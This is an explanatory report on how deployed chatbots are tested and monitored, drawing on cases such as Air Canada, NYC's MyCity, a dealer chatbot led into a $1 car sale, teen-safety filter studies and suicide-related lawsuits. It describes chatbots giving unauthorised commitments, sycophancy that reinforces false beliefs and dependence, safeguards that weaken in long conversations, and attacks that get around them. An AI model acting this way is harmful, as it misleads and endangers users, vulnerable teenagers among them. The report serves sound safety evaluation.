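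The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. It held that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the case may not involve a language model. Either way, a tester who asked Moffatt's question and followed the link in the reply would have found the contradiction. A filter for harmful content would have had nothing to flag because the reply was polite.

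### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in autumn 2023 as part of its MyCity website. The city promised easier access to trusted information from more than 2,000 of its web pages (New York City, 2023). In March 2024, a city commissioner mentioned the Air Canada case at a public panel and said, "That can't happen to government."

Later that month, journalists found the chatbot giving business owners illegal advice. It said that employers could take workers' tips, shops could refuse cash and landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers (The Markup, *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence*, 2024). A week after the first reports, it still gave the minimum wage as $15 an hour, although the city's rate had risen to $16 that year (Allen, *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break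 laws*, 2024).

Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online and promised to fix it. The city added a prominent warning to the web page telling users not to use the responses as legal or professional advice. When The Markup later asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes.

The problems continued for well over a year. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) disputed the city's claim that the chatbot was over 95% accurate. The city had used the number of recorded prompts as the denominator, which was smaller than the number of questions asked. Using all the questions, the auditors calculated an accuracy between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. Users rated 70 answers that July and August, 50 of them negatively. The auditors therefore put negative feedback at 71% of ratings. The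 city put it at about 2.25% of all responses, which treats everyone who gave no rating as satisfied. Neither figure is an error rate, because few users left a rating and annoyed users may have been more likely to leave one.

The auditors also asked whether a restaurant could leave its rubbish five feet from its property line. The chatbot said it had no information on that, but when they repeated the question, it gave a detailed answer. For other questions, changing "nyc" to "NYC" affected the reply. Running each test question once therefore gives only weak evidence, because a single run has a 75% chance of missing an error that occurs in a quarter of replies.

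The city told the auditors that it already red-teamed the chatbot. As evidence, it supplied a one-page summary of a 2023 test, but the summary didn't have enough detail to show whether anyone had checked for inaccurate or inconsistent answers.

In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and listed it among possible budget savings. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), about 22 months after the first reports of its errors.

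### The one-dollar car

The Chevrolet dealer's chatbot had a different problem, because it had no authority to agree to the $1 sale. The agreement was not legally binding, according to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023). Fullpath, which supplied the chatbot, switched it off for that dealer. It had first noticed a problem through an automated alert about unusual traffic on the site, then learned the cause from a social media post. Fullpath's chief executive said that users had spent hours trying to make the chatbot misbehave and that it had resisted many attempts. Business Insider saw some of the logs and confirmed that it often refused.

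A dealer has to decide what its chatbot may promise, write that down and test the chatbot against it. Off-topic requests are a useful early check. Before anyone got the $1 offer, the chatbot had written a computer program at another visitor's request. IMDA recommends asking a chatbot with a narrow purpose unrelated questions to check that it declines them.

The risk grows when a chatbot can act as well as talk. A chatbot connected to a payment system might issue an unauthorised refund, or say it has issued one when it hasn't. Testers then have to compare the reply with the payment records, because the reply alone doesn't show whether a refund was made.

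### Three checks on document search

IMDA compares retrieval-augmented generation to an open-book exam, where a student may answer wrongly because they opened the wrong chapter, or because they misread or ignored the right one. Testers can check separately whether the chatbot retrieved the right text and whether it used that text correctly.

They first check whether the search found the right passages. For each test question, somebody lists the passages that contain the answer, and a program calculates two scores:

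recall = right passages retrieved ÷ all right passages

precision = right passages retrieved ÷ all passages retrieved

Suppose two passages together explain the bereavement rule, and the search returns one of them along with four irrelevant passages. Recall is 50% and precision is 20%. A model can't use a passage it never receives, and IMDA suggests giving priority to recall because models tend to be good at ignoring irrelevant passages.

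The next check is whether the retrieved passages support the reply. A grader splits the reply into separate claims and looks for each one in the passages:

support = claims the passages back ÷ all claims in the reply

Vendors often call this score groundedness or faithfulness.

Finally, the reply has to answer the question. A customer who asks about claiming a refund after a flight gets no help from a reply that only says the airline offers reduced fares, even though that claim is fully supported. If testers have an expected answer, they can measure what is missing:

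completeness = correct claims in the reply ÷ claims in the expected answer

These checks can reveal problems even when the chatbot's answers are correct. A chatbot may retrieve the wrong page and still answer correctly because the model learned the rule in training, but that answer may become wrong when the rule changes. KnowOrNot, a free tool from Singapore's Government Technology Agency, tests for a related weakness by removing one piece of information at a time from the chatbot's documents and checking whether the chatbot replies that it doesn't know the answer.

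### A perfect score for an outdated answer

Suppose an airline used to accept claims for its bereavement discount up to 90 days after issuing the ticket, but since 1 March has accepted them only before travel. The discount and the application form haven't changed. The airline has updated its website, but its chatbot still searches a copy of the old page. In April, a customer about to fly at full price asks the chatbot whether they can claim the discount after the trip.

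The chatbot's reply contains four claims: the airline offers a bereavement discount, customers can apply for it after travelling, they must apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, and they should use the refund form.

| Check | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval recall | The page listed as correct before March | 1 of 1 |
| Support | The retrieved page | 4 of 4 |
| Answers the question | The customer's question | Yes |
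| Accuracy | The airline's current policy | 2 of 4 |

The support score is perfect, but the customer flies and loses the discount. The accuracy score of 50% also understates the problem, because the customer acts on the two false claims. If the model had stated the new rule, the support score would have fallen, even though the customer would have received the right answer.

Only a comparison with the current policy reveals the error. IMDA notes that developers can generate test questions and expected answers from the chatbot's own documents. This takes little effort, but here the expected answers would also contain the old 90-day rule, so the chatbot would get full marks for accuracy as well. IMDA therefore advises keeping both the documents and the expected answers current, and reviewing them more often where outdated information could be dangerous.

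When the airline changes a rule, one precaution is to update the answer key before the documents. The staff member responsible for the rule changes the expected answer and confirms that the chatbot now fails the test. The team then updates the documents and runs the test again. If the chatbot still fails, an old copy of the rule may remain in the system.

In one real case, the MyCity chatbot gave the minimum wage as $15, which had once been correct. Neither the city nor Microsoft, whose AI service the chatbot used, answered Allen's questions about the cause of the errors. The retrieved passages could have helped to show whether a document still listed $15 and needed updating, or listed $16 and the model had failed to use it.

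### Leaks in replies and leaks in features

Some leaks appear in the chatbot's replies, where the model can repeat private training data or the search can retrieve a document that the user has no right to see. To test for this, IMDA suggests planting a canary phrase, an invented marker, in the chatbot's documents or training data and then trying to extract it. Whether a disclosure counts as a leak depends on the audience. A bank's internal chatbot may show employees clients' account balances, for example, but its public chatbot must not. IMDA therefore does not recommend a general benchmark for leaks.

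In a 2026 red-teaming challenge, more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tried to extract data from AI applications. IMDA (2026) reported that simple prompts could succeed, and that applications may struggle to protect data reliably and may perform inconsistently across languages. These observations are initial and do not include failure rates.

Other leaks come from the product around the model. The ChatGPT bug of March 2023 exposed data without anyone asking the model for it. In summer 2025, conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT and Grok appeared in search results. The share button put each conversation on a web page that anyone with the address could open and search engines could list. ChatGPT users had ticked an option to make the conversation discoverable, and OpenAI withdrew that option after press reports.

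A test that only sends prompts and grades replies would miss leaks from shared conversations. Suppose a user asks about an illness, gets an excellent answer and shares the conversation with a sister. Every reply passes, but the conversation leaks when a search engine later lists the page. IMDA's leak tests would miss this too, because they cover prompts, filters and the system prompt. IMDA says its tests complement ordinary software testing and do not replace it.

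Testing the feature itself would take little work. A tester could put a unique phrase in a conversation, share it, open the link without logging in, and check whether the page includes an instruction to search engines not to list it. A few weeks later, they could search for the phrase, then delete the conversation and see whether the public page disappears. The company would also have to ask some users who they think can read a shared conversation, to find out whether people understand the option.

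### Singapore's Starter Kit and pilots

IMDA published version 1.0 of its Starter Kit in January 2026 as voluntary guidance for testing complete applications for five risks before release. Testers first judge the replies as a user would see them, then examine the application's components to find the cause of any failures.

| Risk | Examples of tests |
|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Compare replies with expected answers or source documents; ask off-topic questions |
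| Bias in decisions | Compare error rates between groups; change one detail, such as gender, and see whether the decision changes |
| Undesirable content | Request harmful material directly and indirectly; check for needless refusals |
| Data leakage | Ask for specific private records; look for planted phrases |
| Adversarial prompts | Try to override the chatbot's instructions in a message or through text hidden in a document |

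Unauthorised promises have no category of their own. A car dealer could test for them as undesirable content, which includes breaches of company policy.

IMDA tells organisations to set a pass mark before testing, so that they can't choose one to fit the results. The kit's benchmark test allows none of the most serious known failures, such as illegal content. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, passes an application by default if 95% of its responses are safe, though even one failure on high-stakes advice requires investigation. New York's MyCity would have met a 95% mark for accuracy by the city's count, but not by the auditors'.

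The kit recommends at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a broad one. These numbers are practical but can't rule out uncommon failures. Fifty prompts without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of about 6%, and 200 with a rate of 1.5%. Detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000 independent prompts, far more than the kit's estimate of roughly 10,000. With 10,000, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is only 63%.

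Much of the kit's practical advice comes from the Global AI Assurance Pilot of 2025, which matched 17 organisations with 16 testing firms. Almost all the applications were already in production, mostly with humans in the loop, according to AI Verify Foundation. Changi's airport chatbot was one of them. Others produced more specific lessons:

- Synapxe, Singapore's health technology agency, had a public health chatbot tested with about 500 benchmark cases and 700 adversarial prompts. The testers concluded that synthetic prompts were not enough without realistic user behaviour, and that medical experts had to help set the pass marks.
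- CheckMate, a volunteer-run fact-checking service on WhatsApp, faced 300 prompts from one public benchmark and 100 from another. The testers then wrote 386 of their own to imitate scams and misinformation, and found such tests essential for finding weaknesses specific to the service.
- Tookitaki, which makes software for investigating money laundering, had its case summaries tested on 400 samples. A hundred of these contained realistic errors, such as missing values and inconsistent numbers.

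IMDA's summaries of these three cases give no failure rates. They support the claim that each service needs its own tests, but they don't show how many failures such tests prevent after release. Many of the applications also have human review, unlike a public chatbot, whose users see the reply before any employee does.

A successor to the pilot, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened in July 2025 and also covers AI agents, data leakage and hidden instructions, according to Techgoondu (2025). The OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) lists it as ongoing.

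### Who can supply the right answers

Whole-service testing takes more work than running a public benchmark, mainly because somebody has to write and maintain the answers. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable* puts the work on the 2025 pilot at "hundreds of hours". Running the questions takes little work by comparison, since a program can send them.

For a rough estimate, suppose New York had written one question for each of MyCity's 2,000 web pages, and an expert needed ten minutes to write and check each answer. The work would have taken about 333 hours and, at $100 an hour, cost about $33,000. That is around 6% of the nearly $600,000 that the chatbot's foundations reportedly cost. With a smaller budget, the city could have started with questions where a wrong answer would lead a business to break the law, such as those about tips, cash payments and the minimum wage.

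The supplier of the model usually can't write these answers. Fullpath, which estimated that several hundred dealers used its chatbots, could check them all for unauthorised promises with one set of tests. But only the dealer knows its own prices and opening hours. An airline's answers have to come from the people who set the fare rules, and a city's from the agencies that enforce the law. Customers can't easily spot the errors, because they don't know the answer when they ask. The head of a New York restaurant association told Allen that a chatbot defeats its purpose if owners have to check its answers with their lawyers.

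Operators may also have little financial reason to pay for this work. In the Air Canada case, the tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, which might buy a day of an expert's time, and most misled customers probably never bring a claim. A company that weighs the cost of testing only against its own legal bills will therefore test less than its customers would want.

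## Filters that check each message

A message filter runs on the live conversation, whatever the customer types, while whole-service tests can only use questions that somebody thought to ask. The filter can also stop a bad reply before the customer reads it. But it has to check each message almost instantly, usually without the customer's history or the company's refund rules.

### From a message to an action

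An operator starts with a list of policy categories, such as hate speech, violence and sexual content, and a definition of each. The filter scores each piece of text in every category, usually between 0 and 1. The operator sets a threshold for each category. If a message scores 0.7 for harassment, the filter flags it when the threshold is 0.6 but lets it pass when the threshold is 0.8.

The service can then act on the flag by blocking the message, rewriting the reply, routing the conversation to a stricter model or a person, or alerting somebody, such as a moderator or a parent. The right threshold depends on the action. Showing a helpline number to a user who doesn't need it does little harm, so a service can do that at a low score. Locking an account or contacting a parent requires more certainty.

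Some filters don't produce scores. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) lists blocklists, hash-matching and reasoning models among the company's guardrails. A blocklist contains forbidden terms, and hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. A reasoning model can work through a written policy step by step, but takes longer.

Most chatbots display a reply while the model is still writing it, so a filter that waits for the end can only remove text the user may already have read. *PGuard* (2026), from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a filter that uses the chatbot model's internal calculations to update the risk scores with each new word or word fragment. The application can then report the problem, interrupt the reply or steer it elsewhere. On a model with 122 billion parameters, the filter added between 0.82% and 2.26% to the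 running time. An operator that rents its model through an API can't install such a filter, because it has no access to the model's internals.

### Which failures have a category

To find gaps, Stanley and Lettie first ask which risks guardrail makers claim to cover. Current filters differ widely in how many categories they offer. Kim (2026) reports in *Defensive M2S* that Meta's open filter Llama Guard began with six, and that its second and third versions support the MLCommons hazard list. Nvidia's Nemotron Safety Guard has 13 critical categories and a "Needs Caution" label for less clear cases. Alibaba's filter has 29 categories, which span general content, jailbreaks, multilingual risks, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

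The main commercial filters focus on overt content. *YouthSafe* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API as designed for material such as hate speech, violence and adult content. WildGuard, an open filter, labels messages only as harmful or harmless, so an operator can't set a different action for each type of harm.

The table below compares the eight failure classes with the twelve MLCommons hazards.

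| Failure class | Closest MLCommons hazards | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive or biased output | Hate, defamation | Unequal treatment that shows only across many answers |
| Help with wrongdoing | Violent, non-violent and sex-related crime; child sexual exploitation; weapons | Requests that look harmless one at a time |
| Leakage | Privacy | Business secrets; leaks outside the conversation |
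| False information relied on | Specialised advice, defamation | Most factual errors |
| Unintended commitment or action | None | The whole class |
| Cumulative harm | None | The build-up, though single messages about suicide have a category |
| Context mismatch | None | The user and setting, though sexual content has a category |
| Regression | None | The change itself, though a filter may catch a symptom such as swearing |

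Four of the eight classes have no category of their own, and two others, false information and leakage, have only a partial match. The gap for context mismatch is serious for services that children use, because violations of contextual norms were the most common failure mode in Jiao and colleagues' study of incidents involving children.

Some filters let operators write their own categories, which is probably why Stanley and Lettie could link guardrails to all ten of their risks. But adding a category doesn't guarantee that the filter will catch what it describes. When Yu, Liu and colleagues gave the open filter Aegis a list of risks to young people, the share of risky exchanges it caught rose from 45% to 66%. Llama Guard 3 stayed at about 8% with the same list. A category alone would not be enough to catch false information, because the filter would also need the correct facts.

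### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a service has a million conversations, and 100 of them contain a particular kind of serious failure. Its filter catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

true alerts = 100 × 0.90 = 90

false alerts = 999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Under 1% of the alerts are real. Acceptable conversations outnumber failures by almost 10,000 to one, so even a small error rate on them produces far more false alerts than real ones. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each alert would need about 336 hours to find the 90 real cases, and would never see the ten that the filter missed.

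Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but makes the filter miss more cases. The next table uses invented but plausible error rates for one filter at four thresholds. The second row is the example above.

| Threshold | Real cases caught (of 100) | False-alarm rate | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 99 | 5% | 50,000 | 0.2% |
| Low | 90 | 1% | 10,000 | 0.9% |
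| High | 60 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 6% |
| Very high | 30 | 0.01% | 100 | 23% |

If an alert only displays a helpline number, an operator might reasonably choose the first row. If each alert goes to a parent, 10,000 false alarms would frighten families and lead them to ignore later alerts. The operator might then choose the last row and miss 70 of the 100 real cases.

A second check can ease this conflict. In one setup in *PGuard*, the fast filter scores all traffic and passes only flagged content to a slower reasoning model. If the second check kept 90% of the real alerts in the example and removed 99% of the false ones, 81 real and about 100 false alerts would remain, so about 45% would be real. This calculation assumes the second check doesn't share the first one's mistakes. The second check also can't recover the ten cases the first filter let through.

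If a filter blocks every message it flags, each false alert stops a legitimate conversation. In one of Yu, Liu and colleagues' examples, a filter flagged a teenager's playful exchange with a horror-film character as violent because of words such as "victims". A filter can make the same mistake with a history pupil asking about a massacre or a patient describing an assault. An operator that counts only blocked attacks won't notice these errors, so it also needs a test set of acceptable messages that contain alarming words.

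### What filters missed in young people's conversations

The most detailed evidence by category comes from Yu, Liu and colleagues, who tested filters on conversations between young people and chatbots. Eleven teenagers and four young adults in the US chose which of their chat histories to share, providing 344 conversations from services such as ChatGPT, Character.ai and Snapchat's AI. The researchers split these into 3,999 single exchanges and labelled 918 of them (23%) risky. They also used language models to write more conversations covering rarer risks.

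The test set had 2,921 exchanges, about a quarter of them real. The researchers labelled 1,852 as risky and 1,069 as safe. They tested five existing filters and their own, YouthSafe, which they had trained on other exchanges from the same collection. The paper gives each filter's sensitivity and the share of its flags that were correct. The last column of the table is calculated from those two figures.

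| Filter, with its standard categories | Risky exchanges caught | Flags that were correct | Safe exchanges flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation API | 5% | 91% | 0.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8% | 93% | 1.1% |
| Perspective API | 23% | 70% | 17% |
| WildGuard | 35% | 91% | 6% |
| Aegis | 45% | 86% | 12% |
| YouthSafe | 89% | 88% | 21% |

With its standard categories, each existing filter caught less than half of the risky exchanges. YouthSafe caught most of them, but it also flagged about one in five safe exchanges. Its flags were usually correct only because 63% of the test set was risky. At the same error rates, about 56% of its flags would be correct if 23% of exchanges were risky, as in the young people's own chats, and only about 4% would be correct if 1% were risky.

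The missed exchanges were often ones without offensive language:

- For bad advice and misinformation, every existing filter missed more than half of the risky exchanges, and OpenAI's missed 99%. YouthSafe missed 4%.
- For privacy, Aegis did best of the existing filters and still missed 60%.
- For harm to learning and social development, the existing filters missed between 57% and 100%.
- For self-harm, grooming and mental health, Aegis missed 25%, while the OpenAI, Perspective and Llama Guard filters each missed more than 84%.

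The researchers defined risk broadly, so these figures are hard to compare with the rate of serious failures. In one exchange labelled as undue influence, a chatbot character encourages a teenager's hope of marrying someone, which many parents would not want a filter to block. The 5% for OpenAI's filter is therefore not the share of emergencies it would catch. YouthSafe also had an advantage because its training data used the same definitions and sources as the test. It could do worse on a service with different users.

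The test also ran the filters on one exchange at a time. Three filters that Kim trained to process whole conversations caught between 55% and 99% of gradual attacks in one benchmark. However, a deliberate attack may be easier to recognise than a slowly deepening dependence.

### Abusive and biased output

Filters were built to catch abuse, and the existing ones did relatively well on it. They still missed between 30% (Aegis) and 75% (OpenAI) of the exchanges that Yu, Liu and colleagues had labelled as toxic or abusive. A filter is most likely to catch replies like Luda's insults about minorities, where the wording itself is offensive.

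Bias is harder to detect when it appears as a joke, a stereotype or a small slight. Using the youth categories, Aegis scored 0.54 at identifying bias and discrimination, and YouthSafe scored 0.81. These are F1 scores, which combine sensitivity with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

F1 = 2 × sensitivity × precision ÷ (sensitivity + precision)

A score of 1 is perfect. Neither filter could detect bias that consists of giving different people different advice, because each reply may be polite and reasonable by itself.

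F1 also doesn't show the false-alarm rate. Alibaba's filter averages an F1 of 0.836 on text requests across its benchmarks. If half of a benchmark's requests were harmful, a filter could get that score by catching 83.6% of them while flagging 16.4% of the acceptable ones. In a million mostly acceptable conversations, that false-alarm rate would produce about 164,000 false alerts. To choose a threshold, operators need the false-alarm and miss rates for each category, measured on their own traffic, rather than an average F1 score.

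### When a flag should reach a parent

A correct flag protects people only if it leads to action. Alerts to parents are especially demanding because the service must identify a teenager, recognise a crisis and contact the right adult. ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026, is a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features that the company turns on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. A parent who links an account to the teenager's can receive alerts in certain high-risk situations.

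Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that advises families on technology, had already been testing ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts and repeated many of the tests after the launch. In October, the group's testing arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, based on more than 4,000 prompts.

Part of the testing used 450 prompts about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Psychiatrists had judged beforehand that 251 of these warranted a crisis resource, such as a helpline. According to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), the 450 prompts produced two parent alerts, and neither was repeated during later sensitive conversations. In separate tests on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, conversations of up to an hour produced no alerts.

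Two in 251 is not the alert system's sensitivity, because the psychiatrists judged whether a teenager should get a crisis resource, which is a lower bar than contacting a parent, and one alert could cover several prompts. The pattern is still worrying. Writing for the institute, Fowler (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that testers received four alerts in all, only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. A system that requires such a history would probably raise fewer false alarms, but it would miss a teenager who discloses a crisis for the first time.

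OpenAI disputes the findings, saying that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were active, as ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports. Linking a parent's account can take several hours because OpenAI checks the adult's identity. Once the accounts are linked, the company has promised to send alerts within an hour. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours without producing an alert.

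The delay could explain some of the missing alerts on new accounts, since "several hours" may well be more than three. It can't explain why accounts that had already triggered an alert triggered no more. OpenAI might deliberately limit repeat alerts, but outsiders can't tell whether the classifier missed the later messages, the scores fell below the alert threshold or the service dropped the notification. To find out, OpenAI would have to compare its internal flags with the alerts it sent for the same test accounts.

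The two sides also disagree about help offered in the chat itself. Fowler reports that, among prompts that warranted a crisis resource, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 33% before the launch to 23% afterwards, although ChatGPT more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. OpenAI says its larger-scale data shows an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18s (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). Both could be true, because the total can rise with use while the share falls on a fixed set of prompts. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the share of relevant conversations in which a hotline appeared.

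Teenagers who register as adults may not get these protections. Over a week, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from adult accounts, first hinting that the user was a teenager and later saying the user was 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in a reply, but the accounts stayed in adult mode. OpenAI told Fried that it relies on several signals instead of a stated age and can take up to two weeks to decide, during which it applies some extra protections. Waiting for more evidence reduces the number of adults wrongly treated as children, but a teenager in crisis may need the full protections sooner.

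Some safeguards worked. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play and generally did not give instructions for self-harm. Common Sense Media discloses that it receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates.

### The "Safety Not Found" study

In November 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Harm (CCDH) reported worse results. It tested ChatGPT with simulated child users and classed 41% of the replies as harmful, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). The share doubled to 82% when testers used simple techniques to get around the safeguards. ChatGPT almost never notified a parent when a child appeared to be in crisis.

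CCDH appears to have changed its name recently. Its webinar page, *Regulating ChatGPT Under the DSA* (Center for Countering Digital Hate, 2026), still used the old name in September. In December, Newsroom America's *Kerry Washington-Produced Documentary Tells Story Behind CCDH's Fight for Digital Accountability* (2026) used the new name and identified the founder as Imran Ahmed, who also led the group under its old name.

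Newsroom America's summary of the study gives neither the number of replies nor the rule for calling one harmful. Without them, readers can't calculate the uncertainty around the 41% or explain why Common Sense Media found fewer harmful instructions. The 41% describes replies to prompts CCDH chose, so it doesn't measure how often children's conversations with ChatGPT include harmful replies. It is also unclear how long the parent accounts had been linked, so OpenAI's objection to the October tests might apply here too. CCDH is an advocacy group, and it says its earlier research is helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI.

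That earlier research, published in August 2025, classed 638 of 1,200 replies (53%) as harmful, according to Commbox's *Fake friend*. The fall from 53% to 41% is weak evidence of improvement because the researchers obtained the 1,200 replies through the API, where ChatGPT can behave quite differently than it does in the app, and the two studies may have used different prompts and standards.

Users can also flag harmful replies, but that may achieve little. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a test of ChatGPT's reporting system. Brandstätter (2025) covered the test that October in *ChatGPT's reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns*. The sample is small, and OpenAI may have acted on some reports without replying. But users who hear nothing can't tell whether it acted, and may not bother to report the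 next failure.

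## Harm that builds up over a long conversation

A message filter would find little to flag in this invented conversation. A woman asks a chatbot whether it is odd that her bins have moved twice since Monday, and it replies that the collectors probably moved them. She starts a log, and the chatbot helps her set up a table. A week later she notices that the bins moved on a day when she had a visitor, and the chatbot agrees that the timing is interesting. By the sixtieth message she believes her neighbour is moving the bins to unsettle her. She has stopped answering calls from a friend who thinks it is a coincidence, and the chatbot praises her for trusting her own observations. When she writes that nobody else takes her seriously, it answers that it is always there to listen.

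A grader reading any one of these replies would probably pass it, because none contains abuse or dangerous instructions. The problem is visible only when someone compares the first reply, which offered an ordinary explanation, with the last.

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, give a formal definition. Let g be the risk score of one exchange read alone, and G a score that also takes account of everything before it. In a conversation that is harmful as a whole, risk has accumulated if:

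highest g < τ, but highest G ≥ θ

τ is the threshold for single exchanges and θ is the threshold for the conversation. If τ is 0.6 and every reply about the bins scores 0.2 or less, the filter will never act, however long the conversation lasts. Lowering τ to 0.2 would catch this conversation, but also a great many harmless ones.

### Dependence, false beliefs and weakening safeguards

A user becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot when they rely on it so heavily for comfort or decisions that their other relationships or daily life suffer. This can happen easily because a chatbot is available at any hour and doesn't lose patience. Any one comforting reply may be exactly what the user needed, but the harm builds up as the replies gradually replace other relationships and parts of daily life.

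A chatbot can also reinforce a false belief. The user suggests an interpretation, the chatbot agrees and adds detail, and the user takes this as independent confirmation. In the example, the chatbot's only information about the bins is what the woman has typed, so its agreement is not evidence. Sycophancy speeds this up, which is one reason OpenAI's overly flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 caused alarm.

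The chatbot's caution may weaken as well. A language model writes each reply as a continuation of the conversation so far, including its earlier replies, so after fifty agreeable replies another one is likely. The operator's instructions also become a smaller share of the text. A 300-word system prompt is half of the text when the conversation is 300 words long, but only about 1% when the conversation reaches 30,000 words. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but give an unsafe answer many messages later.

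### The Character.AI case

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with a persona on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October, alleging that the product had drawn her son into an intimate and dependent relationship and that the company had failed to protect or warn a minor. Character.AI expressed its condolences, pointed to new safety features and argued in court that the US Constitution protected the chatbot's output as speech.

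In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, but did not decide whether the chatbot had caused the death. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before the court reached the merits. By then, Character.AI had barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters.

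Jiao and colleagues use the case to explain how they coded incidents involving children. They recorded its main failure as overreliance or misleadingly human-like design, and listed two contributing factors: the service did not direct a user who showed signs of self-harm to crisis help, and it offered emotionally intimate role-play to a minor. They argue that tests of individual outputs can't detect such a case. However, they worked from published reports, so they could not check whether a filter would have passed every message. They propose safety tests of whole sessions, some visibility for guardians and mandatory escalation.

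### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, aged 16, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, according to Edelson (2026), his parents' lawyers. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT fostered their son's dependence on it, discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death.

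According to Fortune (2025), the lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's systems recognised how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of safety. The complaint states that the company's moderation software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports a further allegation that OpenAI could block conversations automatically, and did so for requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to do so for self-harm.

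OpenAI denied responsibility in its formal answer of November 2025. It said that ChatGPT had urged Raine to seek help more than 100 times, that he had shown risk factors for suicide before he used it, and that he had broken the terms of use by getting around its safeguards. Both accounts could be partly right, because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend help and still give harmful replies in between.

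If the complaint's figures are correct, this case differs from the conversation about the bins because a tool that checked single messages flagged the danger hundreds of times, but the response to those flags failed. Even a simple rule might have helped, such as sending an account to a trained reviewer after its third high-confidence flag in a week.

No court has yet tested these claims at trial. In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order re Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined Raine with 11 other suits over ChatGPT so that one judge could manage them all. OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. Plaintiffs in the other suits had argued in their petition that ChatGPT made users dependent by remembering intimate details, imitating human mannerisms, flattering them, being constantly available and prolonging conversations.

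The litigation had grown to about two dozen suits by July 2026, and lawyers told the court there could soon be 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August the judge approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). A federal judge has separately refused to pause a related suit, which alleges that ChatGPT validated a user's paranoid delusions and put family members in danger (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*).

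In October, eight US states sued OpenAI, mainly over safety claims the states consider unfounded. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company worked to build dependence. Four more private suits filed the same day will probably join the California proceedings. The number of suits indicates how many people blame ChatGPT for serious harm, not how often a court would agree with them.

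### OpenAI's estimates and safeguards

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published plans to improve its content blocking and make emergency services easier to reach. Over the following weeks it introduced parental controls and began sending some sensitive conversations to models that reason longer before replying. It had already added reminders to take a break during long sessions.

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many users show signs of trouble in a given week. The last column below applies those estimates to the 800 million weekly users it announced that month.

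| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

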